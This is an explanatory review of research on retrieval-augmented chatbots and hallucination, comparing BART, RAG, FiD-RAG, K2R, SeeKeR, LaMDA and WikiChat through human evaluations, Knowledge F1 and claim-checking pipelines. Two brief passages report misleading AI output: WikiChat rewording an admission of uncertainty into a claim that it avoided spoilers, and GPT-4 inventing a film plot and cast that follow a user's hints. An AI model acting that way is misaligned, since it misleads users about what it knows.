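Each system took the wizard's place in conversations from the unseen part of Wizard of Wikipedia. It read everything said so far and wrote the next reply. The annotators, who were researchers in the same lab, judged 100 replies per system on four points:

- whether the reply made sense, both in itself and in the conversation
- whether it was engaging and made them want to continue
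- whether it contained some correct knowledge
- whether some of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of ideas

The results were as follows:

| System | Passages | Some false content | Rough 95% interval | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 59–77% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 11–26% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 15–31% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
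| RAG-Token with re-ranking | 5 | 20.9% | 14–30% | 97.7% | 77.9% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 5–17% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 15.6% | 10–24% | 94.3% | 73.0% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Only | 5 | 21.0% | 14–30% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 4–15% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 13–29% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The intervals are approximate. They use Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages from small samples, and assume 100 judgments per system. The actual totals must have differed slightly, because no count out of 100 gives 68.2%. Replies that the annotators marked as unclear may explain the difference.

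To compare two systems with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rough margin of error on the difference is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

FiD-RAG with five passages made false statements 60 percentage points less often than BART alone (interval 50 to 71), a gap too large to be explained by chance. Shuster and colleagues report a reduction of "over 60%" in their introduction, which matches the drop in percentage points. The drop is 88% relative to BART's rate.

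The ranking of the retrieval systems is much less certain. RAG-Token had 7.4 points more false replies than RAG-Sequence, but the interval runs from −2 to 17 points. The difference is consistent with RAG-Token mixing facts from separate passages, but 100 replies per system are too few to confirm it.

A reply could contain both correct knowledge and a false claim. RAG-Token with re-ranking had the highest share of replies with correct knowledge, but about a fifth of them still contained false content. Replies that mix the two may be especially misleading, since the correct part makes the false part more credible.

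BART without retrieval scored highest for engagement, although two thirds of its replies contained something false. FiD-RAG scored 7.5 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance (the interval is −18 to 3). RAG-Sequence scored 14.3 points lower, which is harder to attribute to chance. Shuster and colleagues attribute such drops to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text. The Doc-Only version of RAG-Turn was almost as engaging as BART, but 21.0% of its replies contained something false.

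### The same conversations with and without retrieval

Shuster and colleagues print replies from several systems to the remark about Thierry Henry and to the question about a favourite Elvis Presley song.

| Who replied | Thierry Henry | Elvis Presley |
|---|---|---|
| The human wizard | Henry was good and is a retired French professional footballer. | "Hounddog", which the wizard's grandfather heard Elvis sing live in Memphis |
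| BART alone | Henry is a great player, born in 1931, who played for England's youth teams. | "Love Me Do", which came out in 1999 |
| RAG-Token | Henry was born in 1977 and is a French football coach and former player. | (no reply printed) |
| FiD-RAG | Henry was born in 1977 and is the current manager of the French club Monaco. | "Heartbreak Hotel", a number one hit in the United States from 1956 |

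"Love Me Do" is a Beatles song from 1962, so BART got both the artist and the year wrong. FiD-RAG named a real Elvis song with the right year. Its claim about Monaco was out of date by the time of the paper, but Henry held the job when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made.

The human wizard's answer about Elvis includes a family memory, while FiD-RAG's reads more like an entry in a reference book. Replies like FiD-RAG's may be why the retrieval systems were somewhat less engaging.

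### Why ordinary word overlap misses the effect

Researchers often score a chatbot with ordinary F1, which uses the same formula as Knowledge F1 but compares the chatbot's reply with the human's reply instead of the human's source. Both scores equal twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

Not counting punctuation and the word "a", the human reply about Henry has 9 words and BART's has 16. They share four words, "he" (twice), "is" and "was", so BART's score is 8/25, or 0.32. RAG-Token's reply has 18 words and shares five with the human reply, including "French" and "professional", so its score is 10/27, or 0.37. BART's false reply scores nearly as well as RAG-Token's true one. Changing BART's "1931" to "1977" would not raise its score, because the human reply doesn't mention a birth year.

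Shuster and colleagues calculated F1 and Knowledge F1, both multiplied by 100, for the validation conversations on familiar topics:

| Reply | F1 (overlap with the human's reply) | Knowledge F1 (overlap with the human's source) |
|---|---|---|
| The human's own reply | 100 | 35.9 |
| The source text, copied out | 35.9 | 100 |
| BART alone | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| BART with RAG-Token, 5 passages | 22.5 | 26.0 |
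| BART given the human's source text | 39.1 | 61.2 |

Retrieval raised F1 by 1.5 points and Knowledge F1 by 8.3. Anyone who looked only at F1 would have concluded that retrieval hardly mattered.

The way a system picks its words can also change Knowledge F1 while barely affecting F1. Beam search builds several likely replies in parallel and returns the best one, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. When Shuster and colleagues switched the re-ranked RAG-Token system from beam search to a cautious form of sampling, F1 went from 23.1 to 23.0, but Knowledge F1 fell from 26.5 to 24.0. With freer sampling, Knowledge F1 fell to 19.3.

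A model might also gain points just by copying common words from encyclopedic text. In an experiment that helps check this, Shuster and colleagues replaced the trained retriever with BART's own encoder, so that the same network searched for passages and processed them. The system scored 17.7 on Knowledge F1 when it searched all of Wikipedia, the same as BART with no passages. It scored 28.5 when it searched only the opening paragraphs of about 3,000 articles on the dataset's topics. The generator received five passages in both cases, so encyclopedic text helped only when it was relevant.

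Knowledge F1 still does not measure truth. A wrong digit in a year barely lowers the score because it changes only one word out of perhaps twenty, and a true reply about "Heartbreak Hotel" scores low if the human's source was about "Hound Dog". Knowledge F1 is most useful for comparing averages. Across the nine systems that the annotators judged, its correlation with the share of false replies was −0.95, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. Shuster and colleagues also tried Rare F1, which compares a reply with the human's but counts only infrequent words. Its correlation was −0.84, and it can be calculated without knowing which source the human used.

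These figures are high partly because BART was far worse than every other system on both measures. In the published scores for the eight retrieval systems on new topics, Knowledge F1 has a correlation of between −0.7 and −0.8 with the rate of false content. RAG-Sequence and the re-ranked RAG-Token had nearly the same Knowledge F1 there (24.6 and 24.4), but annotators found false content in 9.6% of one system's replies and 20.9% of the other's.

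Telling which individual replies are false is harder still. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human labels on single replies. One measure, related to Knowledge F1, rates a reply by how close its meaning is to that of the source text. It scored 0.43 on replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. It did better on other datasets, averaging 0.65. GPT-4, a later and much larger model from OpenAI, was the most consistent, averaging 0.74 on a slightly different scale where random guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56.

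### Familiar and new topics

Retrieval helped on both familiar and new topics. Knowledge F1 in the test conversations was:

| System | Familiar topics | New topics | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 17.4 | 15.0 | 14% |
| RAG-Token with re-ranking | 26.5 | 24.3 | 8% |
| FiD-RAG | 29.6 | 27.8 | 6% |
| FiD-RAG with re-ranking | 29.7 | 27.1 | 9% |

The best system scored 12.3 points higher than BART alone on familiar topics, a gain of 71%, and 12.8 points higher on new topics, a gain of 85%. The percentage gain was larger on new topics mainly because BART scored lower there.

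BART had trained on the wizards' conversations about the familiar topics and could reuse some of what they had said. For new topics, it had only what it had learned in earlier training. A retriever can search for either kind of topic in the same way, and RAG-Token's search was only slightly worse for new ones. In the validation conversations, its top passage contained the wizard's chosen sentence 28.1% of the time for familiar topics and 25.7% for new ones.

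The annotators judged only replies on new topics. BART alone would probably have made fewer false statements on familiar topics, so the reduction from 68.2% to 7.9% may be larger than the reduction across all topics.

Keyword search achieved much of the improvement. Shuster and colleagues replaced the dense retriever with TF-IDF, an older keyword method similar to BM25. On familiar topics in the validation conversations, RAG-Token scored 23.0 with TF-IDF and 26.0 with the dense retriever, while BART alone scored 17.7. TF-IDF therefore provided nearly two thirds of the gain. On new topics the gap was smaller, with 21.6 for TF-IDF and 22.7 for the dense retriever.

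The choice of generator mattered less than whether it received retrieved passages. On familiar topics in the test conversations, RAG-Token raised Knowledge F1 from 16.3 to 23.7 for a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot and from 14.6 to 25.9 for T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. BlenderBot had learned from Reddit discussions and T5 from web pages, which are very different kinds of text, so the benefit of retrieval was not specific to BART.

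All these systems scored far below the 61.2 that BART reached when given the human's source text. FiD-RAG scored 30.0 in the validation conversations, closing a little over a quarter of the gap. Part of the remaining gap is harmless, since another passage may support an equally good reply. But narrowing the search from all of Wikipedia to only the openings of articles on the dataset's topics raised RAG-Token's score on new topics from 22.7 to 26.3.

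### More passages, more false statements

Beyond five passages, FiD-RAG's Knowledge F1 fell on new topics as it had on familiar ones, and the annotators found more false statements. The table combines the automatic scores from validation conversations on new topics with the annotators' judgments of test replies:

| Passages | Perplexity | F1 | Knowledge F1 | Replies with false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
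| 1 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 23.0 | not judged |
| 5 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 7.9% |
| 25 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 19.8% |
| 50 | 12.6 | 22.1 | 19.1 | not judged |
| 100 | 13.6 | 21.4 | 16.6 | not judged |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words the human wrote, and lower is better. The system with 25 passages had the best perplexity and F1 in the table, but annotators found false content in more than twice as many of its replies as in those of the system with five passages. The difference is 11.9 percentage points, with a rough interval from 3 to 21. With 100 passages, Knowledge F1 was not much higher than BART's score without any passages.

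RAG-Token's share of false replies also rose, from 17.0% with 5 passages to 21.5% with 25, but that difference could be due to chance. RAG-Sequence's Knowledge F1 on new topics stayed at about 24.3 however many passages it used, but its F1 fell from 21.1 with one passage to 19.9 with 50. Shuster and colleagues suggest that considering more candidate replies leads the system towards ones that match the source closely but sound less like conversation.

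A lack of training on long inputs probably isn't the whole explanation for FiD-RAG. In a separate comparison, Shuster and colleagues trained Fusion-in-Decoder models with 20 passages per conversation but gave them only five when generating replies, because Knowledge F1 fell with more.

### Larger generators that used the passages less

Larger language models usually write more fluently, and one might expect them to make better use of a passage too. BlenderBot did the opposite. Shuster and colleagues gave three sizes of it the same RAG-Token design with five passages:

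| BlenderBot's parameters | Knowledge F1, familiar topics | Knowledge F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| 400 million | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| 3 billion | 20.2 | 18.7 |

The largest version predicted the human replies better than the 400-million-parameter one, with a perplexity of 8.2 against 9.2 on familiar topics. Shuster and colleagues suspect that the largest version relied on its conversational fluency and so used the passages less.

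A shortage of input space may also have contributed. *Reducing Hallucination in Conversational Agents*, a web page with code and models from Shuster, Poff and colleagues, gives instructions for training the largest BlenderBot with retrieval. The instructions add 128 positions to the model's input so that it can retain more of the retrieved text. The published comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

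Unlike BlenderBot, T5 scored about the same on Knowledge F1 when its size rose from 220 to 770 million parameters. Its score went from 25.5 to 25.2 on familiar topics and from 22.4 to 22.9 on new ones. The annotators judged only systems built on BART, so it is unknown whether the largest BlenderBot also made more false statements than the smaller ones. No generator had more than about 3 billion parameters, so the experiments are a poor guide to models hundreds of times larger.

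### Small gains in conversations about films

The second dataset, CMU_DoG, gave much weaker results. Shuster and colleagues kept the conversations about two of its 30 films out of training to test the systems on new topics. The retriever had to find the right section about the film in Wikipedia, whereas earlier researchers had given it to their systems. For the 28 familiar films, Knowledge F1 rose from 6.6 for BART alone to 9.1 for FiD-RAG. For the two new films, it rose from 5.7 to 8.9. Ordinary F1 fell by about one point in both cases.

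BART scored only 8.6 on the familiar films even when it received the right text, so poor retrieval was not the main obstacle. The people in these conversations seldom reused the wording of their source, and their replies had a Knowledge F1 of 5.2, compared with 35.9 in Wizard of Wikipedia. Training a model to imitate them does little to make it use a passage, and leaves little overlap for Knowledge F1 to measure. Without human judgments of the models' replies, the small gains do not show whether retrieval prevented many or few false statements about films.

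### How the judging may have favoured retrieval

For each reply in the human evaluation, annotators saw the human wizard's reply and source text, along with the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the system's reply. This made it easy to confirm claims that a retrieval system had taken from a passage. BART without retrieval had no passage to show, so annotators could probably tell which replies came from it, and they would have had to check more of its claims elsewhere. They may have marked some of its true but unfamiliar claims as false. A reply that repeated an error from a retrieved passage would have looked correct.

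The annotators were also colleagues of the people who built the systems. Their expertise may have made them careful, but they probably knew which result the authors hoped for.

These biases would have to be very large to explain the whole effect. If a third of the BART replies judged false were actually true, and annotators missed as many false FiD-RAG replies as they found, about 45% of BART's replies and 16% of FiD-RAG's would be false. Retrieval would still have cut the rate of false replies by nearly two thirds.

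The more serious limitation is that the annotators judged single replies in conversations that two people had written, so none of the systems had to continue from its own earlier mistakes or deal with a user who had responded to them. Wizard of Wikipedia conversations also involve more factual claims than small talk does. The 68.2% figure therefore describes BART in conversations that call for facts, and it counts any reply with at least one false element, even if the rest of the reply is true.

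### Results from live conversations

Two of the same researchers soon took part in a test with live conversations. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, compared BART alone with a version that wrote a search query, sent it to the search engine Bing and used the results through Fusion-in-Decoder. Both versions had trained on a new set of conversations in which one speaker could search the web. Crowdworkers then chatted with each version in conversations of 15 messages and judged every reply as they went along:

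| | BART alone | BART with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Replies judged | 764 | 757 |

Search reduced the share of incorrect replies by a quarter, far less than the 88% reduction in the earlier experiment. The difference of 1.8 percentage points has a rough interval from −0.6 to 4.2, so it could be due to chance. The interval should be a little wider, because the replies came from only about 100 conversations per version and replies within the same conversation are not independent.

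BART's error rate was also about a tenth of what the lab's annotators had found. The crowdworkers played characters with everyday interests, such as tennis, which may have led to fewer factual claims. They also judged the replies while chatting, so they could easily have missed errors on unfamiliar topics. If they overlooked most errors in both versions, the test would understate how many percentage points search took off the error rate, though not necessarily the proportional reduction.

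Engagement rose by 11.5 points with search, whereas it had fallen with most of the earlier retrieval systems. The crowdworkers were talking about interests assigned to them, and a bot that can look up a recent show or a nearby restaurant has more to offer than one that answers with generalities.

Knowledge F1 barely changed in Komeili and colleagues' test conversations, from 6.8 for BART alone to 6.9 with the search engine. The human speakers had chosen from the whole web, and Wikipedia accounted for only 8.6% of their searches in the validation conversations, so a system was unlikely to find the same sentences. Komeili and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the human's source text. As they increased the share of this extra training from zero to 95%, Knowledge F1 rose from 6.9 to 9.6, but F1 fell from 17.9 to 9.3. A model can therefore get a high Knowledge F1 by copying its source,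 even if it converses badly.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested FiD-RAG in longer conversations, independently of the lab that built it. Students at Emory University held 100 conversations of at least 30 turns with each of four chatbots. Separate evaluators, trained on example conversations, labelled every reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, including factual errors. Nearly 90% of FiD-RAG's replies were relevant to the conversation. In an earlier pilot with ten conversations per chatbot, students rated its quality 3.5 out of 5, below two versions of BlenderBot at 4.1 and 3.8.

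Finch and colleagues did not test BART alone, so their study cannot show how many errors retrieval prevented. Factual errors were a poor predictor of how highly students rated a conversation, even though the differences in error rate between every pair of the four chatbots were statistically significant. Violations of common sense, which occurred in about 15% to 20% of the chatbots' replies, predicted the ratings much better.

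## Does it help to settle the facts before phrasing the reply?

A single-step system such as FiD-RAG has to find the relevant fact in its passages and turn it into a conversational reply at the same time. Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, divided this work between two models. Their system, Knowledge to Response (K2R), first writes down a relevant fact and then writes a reply that uses it:

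$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\,p(k\mid x,z)\qquad\hat y=\arg\max_y\,p(y\mid x,\hat k)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $z$ the retrieved passages, $\hat k$ the likeliest statement of the fact and $\hat y$ the likeliest reply.

In the main version, the first model is RAG-Token and the second is BART. Wizard of Wikipedia provides training examples for both, because each human wizard chose a sentence before replying. The first model learns to produce that sentence, and the second learns to write the wizard's reply from the sentence and the conversation. The second model receives no passages, so it cannot mix them up, but it can still add false claims from memory. If the first model mixes them up, anyone who reads the intermediate sentence can see the error.

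### Does the reply follow the fact?

Adolphs and colleagues tested whether the second model used the fact by replacing it. In a conversation about huskies, one speaker guessed that they were working dogs in the north. K2R's first model wrote that huskies take part in sled dog racing, and the reply matched. The researchers then substituted an invented fact, that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. K2R now replied that huskies work as delivery dogs for companies such as Starbucks. The reply followed the intermediate fact even when that fact was false.

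Adolphs and colleagues also built a version of K2R with an adjustable level of trust in the fact. For each training example, they drew a random number $p$ between 0 and 1 and replaced the right fact with a random one with probability $1-p$. They gave the model $p$ as a score from 0 to 10, which the operator can set after training. Raising the score from 0 to 10 increased the word overlap between K2R's own fact and its reply from 37.9% to 66.8%, and Knowledge F1, the overlap with the human's source, from 22.4 to 27.2. These figures compare settings of the same model. The standard K2R scored 29.2 on Knowledge F1, compared with 26.1 for RAG-Token, a single-step system.

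Expert annotators then judged 100 replies per system on new topics, using the definitions from the first dialogue experiments:

| System | Some false content | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| RAG-Token | 16% | 94% | 66% |
| K2R | 7% | 92% | 53% |

K2R produced less false content than RAG-Token, but with 100 replies per system, the 9-point difference is only just larger than chance would readily explain. K2R's rate is close to the 7.9% that FiD-RAG reached in a single step in the earlier experiment, so a better way of combining passages may work as well as the extra step. K2R was also 13 points less engaging than RAG-Token, though chance could just about explain that difference.

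The two models can be trained for different tasks, which is a practical advantage. Adolphs and colleagues used a question-answering model for the first step and a dialogue model for the second, with no further training. The first model alone answered 46.7% of a set of Google questions correctly, but only 39.0% of K2R's replies contained the right answer, so the second step lost some correct answers. When the researchers generated 30 candidate replies instead of 3 and picked one that contained the first model's answer, the share rose to 46.3%. Crowdworkers preferred K2R's replies to the bare answers in about two thirds of comparisons and found them more knowledgeable, although K2R took its answers from the same model.

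### One model for searching, selecting and replying

*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) added a search step and used one network for all three tasks. Its 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, SeeKeR, writes a query for a web search engine, copies relevant sentences from up to five results, and then writes the reply. A marker in the input determines which of the three texts it produces.

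Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with SeeKeR and 100 with each of two BlenderBots. BlenderBot 2 also searches the web, but it writes its reply directly from the results:

| System | Factually incorrect | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1, no search | 9.1% | 36.2% | 78.7% |
| BlenderBot 2, search and reply | 4.2% | 27.9% | 83.5% |
| SeeKeR, search, select and reply | 3.9% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

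The difference in errors between the two searching systems could easily be due to chance. Because SeeKeR gave knowledgeable replies far more often, it may have made fewer errors per factual claim, but the crowdworkers did not count claims. SeeKeR was also trained on a different mix of text, and BlenderBot 1 made fewer errors when the researchers retrained it on that mix. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the separate fact step.

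SeeKeR's mistakes show how an error passes from one stage to the next. In one conversation, it gave the wrong birth year for the director Wong Kar-wai because it copied the year from the film database IMDb, which differed from Wikipedia. In a separate test of completing news prompts, a version of SeeKeR credited the author Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander. The search had returned a page that mentioned both authors, and the model confused them. Writing out the fact first does not stop the model from crediting one person with another's work, but it makes the source of the mistake easier to find.

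Some of SeeKeR's replies were also dull. In one conversation, it recited facts about the basketball player Tacko Fall instead of responding to its partner. But it was the most engaging of the three chatbots overall, so settling the facts in a separate step does not have to make conversation worse.

### Revising a draft after a search

K2R and SeeKeR choose a fact before they start on the reply. LaMDA, a family of Google chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters, instead drafts a reply from memory, looks up the claims in the draft and then rewrites it (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022).

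In one example, a user asks about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft reply praises her work and adds that she inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searches for both names twice and finds no support for the claim, but one result mentions that Gascoigne practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The final reply replaces the claim about Miró with this fact and a link, and keeps the draft's enthusiastic tone.

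After each search, the first word LaMDA writes determines whether the rest of the text goes to the user or to its tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator). It learned this from examples in which crowdworkers looked up and corrected the claims in a conversation.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 784 turns of conversation from a dataset by Dinan and colleagues. Authoritative sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world, though some of the unsupported replies may also have been true. Crowdworkers who could use a search system did much better than LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues say their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

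### One reply in seven stages

WikiChat, a chatbot from Stanford University (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), combines looking up facts first with drafting first and checking afterwards. A language model searches Wikipedia for facts and, separately, drafts a reply from memory. The system then checks every claim in the draft before using it. Each stage is a prompt to the same model, usually with a few worked examples, so the model needs no further training. The best version used GPT-4.

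One worked example concerns Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii that erupted in 1984 and again from 27 November 2022. The user has recently seen it erupt and asks when the eruption started. The draft, the claim and the check below follow that example, and the other outputs are illustrations:

1. The model writes a search query, such as "latest eruption of Mauna Loa", and notes that the user needs recent information. A search system returns three Wikipedia passages, taking the date into account.
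2. The model extracts the relevant parts of these passages as short statements and discards the rest. Among them is the date in November 2022.
3. Without seeing the passages, the model drafts a reply from memory, which gives the date as 25 March 1984.
4. The model splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own. The "it" in the draft becomes "the last eruption of Mauna Loa".
5. The system retrieves two passages for each claim. The model reasons in writing about whether they support the claim, refute it or contain too little information. Here they refute it, because the volcano erupted again in 2022, and the system drops the claim.
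6. The model writes a new reply from the extracted statements and any claims that passed the check.
7. The model scores this reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct treatment of time, then revises it. The user sees only the result, which gives the date in November 2022.

The draft gave one eruption the date of another. Searching Wikipedia for the date alone would have missed the error, because an eruption did start on 25 March 1984. The second stage also has to deal with similar names. One of its worked examples pairs a query about Bruce Willis's age with a passage that gives Matt Willis's age.

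If no facts remain after the fifth stage, WikiChat passes "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the last stage for rewording. This happened in 12.7% of the GPT-4 version's turns. The rewording can hide the admission. When a user asked about ethical dilemmas in the film *M3GAN*, WikiChat replied that it did not want to spoil the plot, so the user could easily infer that it had the answer.

### Accuracy on popular, rare and recent topics

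Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user who had seen only the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article. Each chatbot held 20 conversations about popular topics such as Barack Obama, 20 about topics whose articles had fewer than 1,000 views, and 20 about topics from early 2023, after the models' training text ended. Three crowdworkers judged each claim against passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported:

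| System | Popular | Rare | Recent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| WikiChat with LLaMA | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| LLaMA alone | 83.9 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 40.9 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 |

LLaMA is an open model from Meta, here with 7 billion parameters. Atlas has 3 billion and writes its replies directly from retrieved passages.

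WikiChat's advantage over GPT-4 was small on popular topics and very large on rare and recent ones. But GPT-4 had no retrieved passages, so this comparison combines the benefit of retrieval with the benefit of separate stages. Comparing WikiChat with Atlas, which searched the same copy of Wikipedia, gives a better estimate of what the stages add. WikiChat with LLaMA was only 2.3 points more accurate than Atlas, although its model was more than twice as large. It made 3.3 claims per turn against 1.4 for Atlas, and GPT-4 rated its replies 4.3 out of 5 for information, against 2.8. In this comparison, the separate stages mainly made the replies fuller at about the same accuracy.

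The scoring favours systems that use Wikipedia, since a true claim missing from Wikipedia counts as an error. Error rates also look lower when measured per claim than per reply, because a reply can contain several claims. WikiChat with GPT-4 made 3.6 claims per turn, so if its errors were spread at random, about 9% of its replies would contain at least one unsupported claim ($1-0.973^{3.6}$). That is similar to FiD-RAG's rate of false replies, though the two systems were tested on different topics and judged differently.

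Semnani and colleagues also asked 40 people to chat for five turns about a recent topic of their choice, without knowing whether they were talking to WikiChat or GPT-4. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. The participants rated WikiChat's replies 3.8 out of 5 and GPT-4's 3.4, a much smaller gap. Many did not notice GPT-4's errors. One asked about *Reality*, a 2023 film about a whistleblower, and GPT-4 described a thriller set in a virtual-reality game. When the participant mentioned a whistleblower, GPT-4 added one to its plot. The participant was delighted when it then invented a cast that included Tom Holland and Rami Malek.

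### What the stages contributed

Semnani and colleagues did not measure accuracy with each stage removed, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from claim checking. In the GPT-4 version, 73% of the claims in the final replies came from the first search and 27% from the checked draft. Without the draft and its checks, the replies might therefore have been about as accurate but contained fewer claims.

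The check passed 80% of the draft's claims on popular topics, 55% on rare ones and 44% on recent ones. The draft stage used the same prompt as GPT-4 alone, so these rates should be close to GPT-4's own accuracy if the check works well. They are close on rare and recent topics, but on popular topics the crowdworkers had judged 94.9% of GPT-4's claims correct. About three quarters of the claims that the check rejected on popular topics were therefore probably true. The checker saw only two passages per claim, while the crowdworkers saw five.

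The last stage made replies somewhat more natural, relevant and informative. In the GPT-4 version, scores for these qualities rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5. GPT-4 also did the scoring, and its agreement with a human judge was weak for some qualities.

All this work was expensive at 2023 prices:

| System | Seconds per turn | Cents per claim |
|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 26.6 | 19.6 |
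| GPT-4 alone | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| WikiChat with LLaMA | 7.6 | negligible |
| LLaMA alone | 1.6 | negligible |

A WikiChat reply cost about 70 cents at 3.6 claims per turn, while a GPT-4 reply cost about 2 cents. Searching Wikipedia took only 0.2 seconds of each turn, and waiting for GPT-4 took nearly all the rest. Five participants in the user study complained about the delay.

To make the system faster, Semnani and colleagues trained LLaMA on 37,499 recorded inputs and outputs from the GPT-4 version's stages. They also merged the last two stages and removed the written reasoning from the checks and the final revision, with no measurable loss of quality. The result is the LLaMA version in the tables.

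### Deleting or repairing unsupported claims

More recent systems often check claims after drafting. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, describes two designs. One has a language model review the whole draft. The other splits the draft into claims, checks each against retrieved text, and then changes or removes the unsupported ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves more documents when it has low confidence in a claim, and flags the claim for the user if it still cannot verify it.

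Checking can also happen before the model writes anything. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a question-answering system that splits retrieved text into three-sentence pieces, scores them and keeps the best five. When the first search gives ambiguous results, the system looks for the subject's own Wikipedia page, trying titles such as "X (politician)" and then disambiguation pages. According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), choosing the evidence first reduces the work of later checks, but a missed passage can keep a true fact out of the reply. The model has more freedom if it drafts first, but the system then has to trace each claim back to a source.

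Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways to handle a claim that fails the check. They used 916 flagged answers from tasks that involved answering questions, summarising text and describing data, but none from conversations. One source text said that a woman could receive 15 years in prison, and the answer added that police had arrested her on 26 March. Deleting the claim removed the possible 15-year prison term, which the source supported, along with the unsupported date, while rewriting it removed only the date.

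| Action on claims that fail | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column comes from Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model. Its percentages are too high, because the same model found unsupported content in 78% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Two other models ranked the actions in the same order, so the trade-off is more reliable than the percentages. Replacement could also go wrong, as in one restaurant description where it swapped a claim about the atmosphere for a sentence about the menu.

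The checker caught 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but it also flagged 27% of the others. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. That last figure depends on how often the generator makes errors. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are unsupported, $r$ the share of those that the checker catches and $f$ the share of good claims that it flags by mistake, the share of flagged claims that are unsupported is:

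$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With Mulakkayala and colleagues' values for $r$ and $f$, this gives:

| Unsupported claims in the draft | Flagged claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|
| 50% | 76% |
| 17% (their data) | 40% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

The same checker therefore does more harm as the generator improves, because most of the claims it removes are then correct. This may be why WikiChat's check rejected so many true claims on popular topics, where GPT-4 made few errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested checkers of bibliographic citations, similarly found that checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flagged items. Checkers that could call tools cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a proportionate gain.

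A checker may also repeat the generator's mistakes. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model may repeat its own bias when checking its draft, and that a check based on one source depends on what that source covers. WikiChat has both weaknesses, since GPT-4 wrote and checked the claims and all the evidence came from Wikipedia.

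### Separate stages with stronger models

Strong models can take in far more text at once than BART could, which weakens the case for preparing the facts in advance. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o questions about very long documents. The simplest successful method, which retrieved passages and put them in their original order, answered 93.1% of the questions in one test correctly, 2 to 8 points more than two systems that first summarised the text in several stages. The researchers suggest that the summaries lost information. WikiChat's second stage also condenses passages, so it might have the same drawback with a model that could read them in full.

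An additional stage can also require much more computation for little gain in accuracy. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared ordinary retrieval with a system that first had a language model compile research papers into a small wiki. The wiki system organised evidence from several papers better, but it used about 21 times as many tokens per question, and the study did not establish that the system's citations supported its claims more often.

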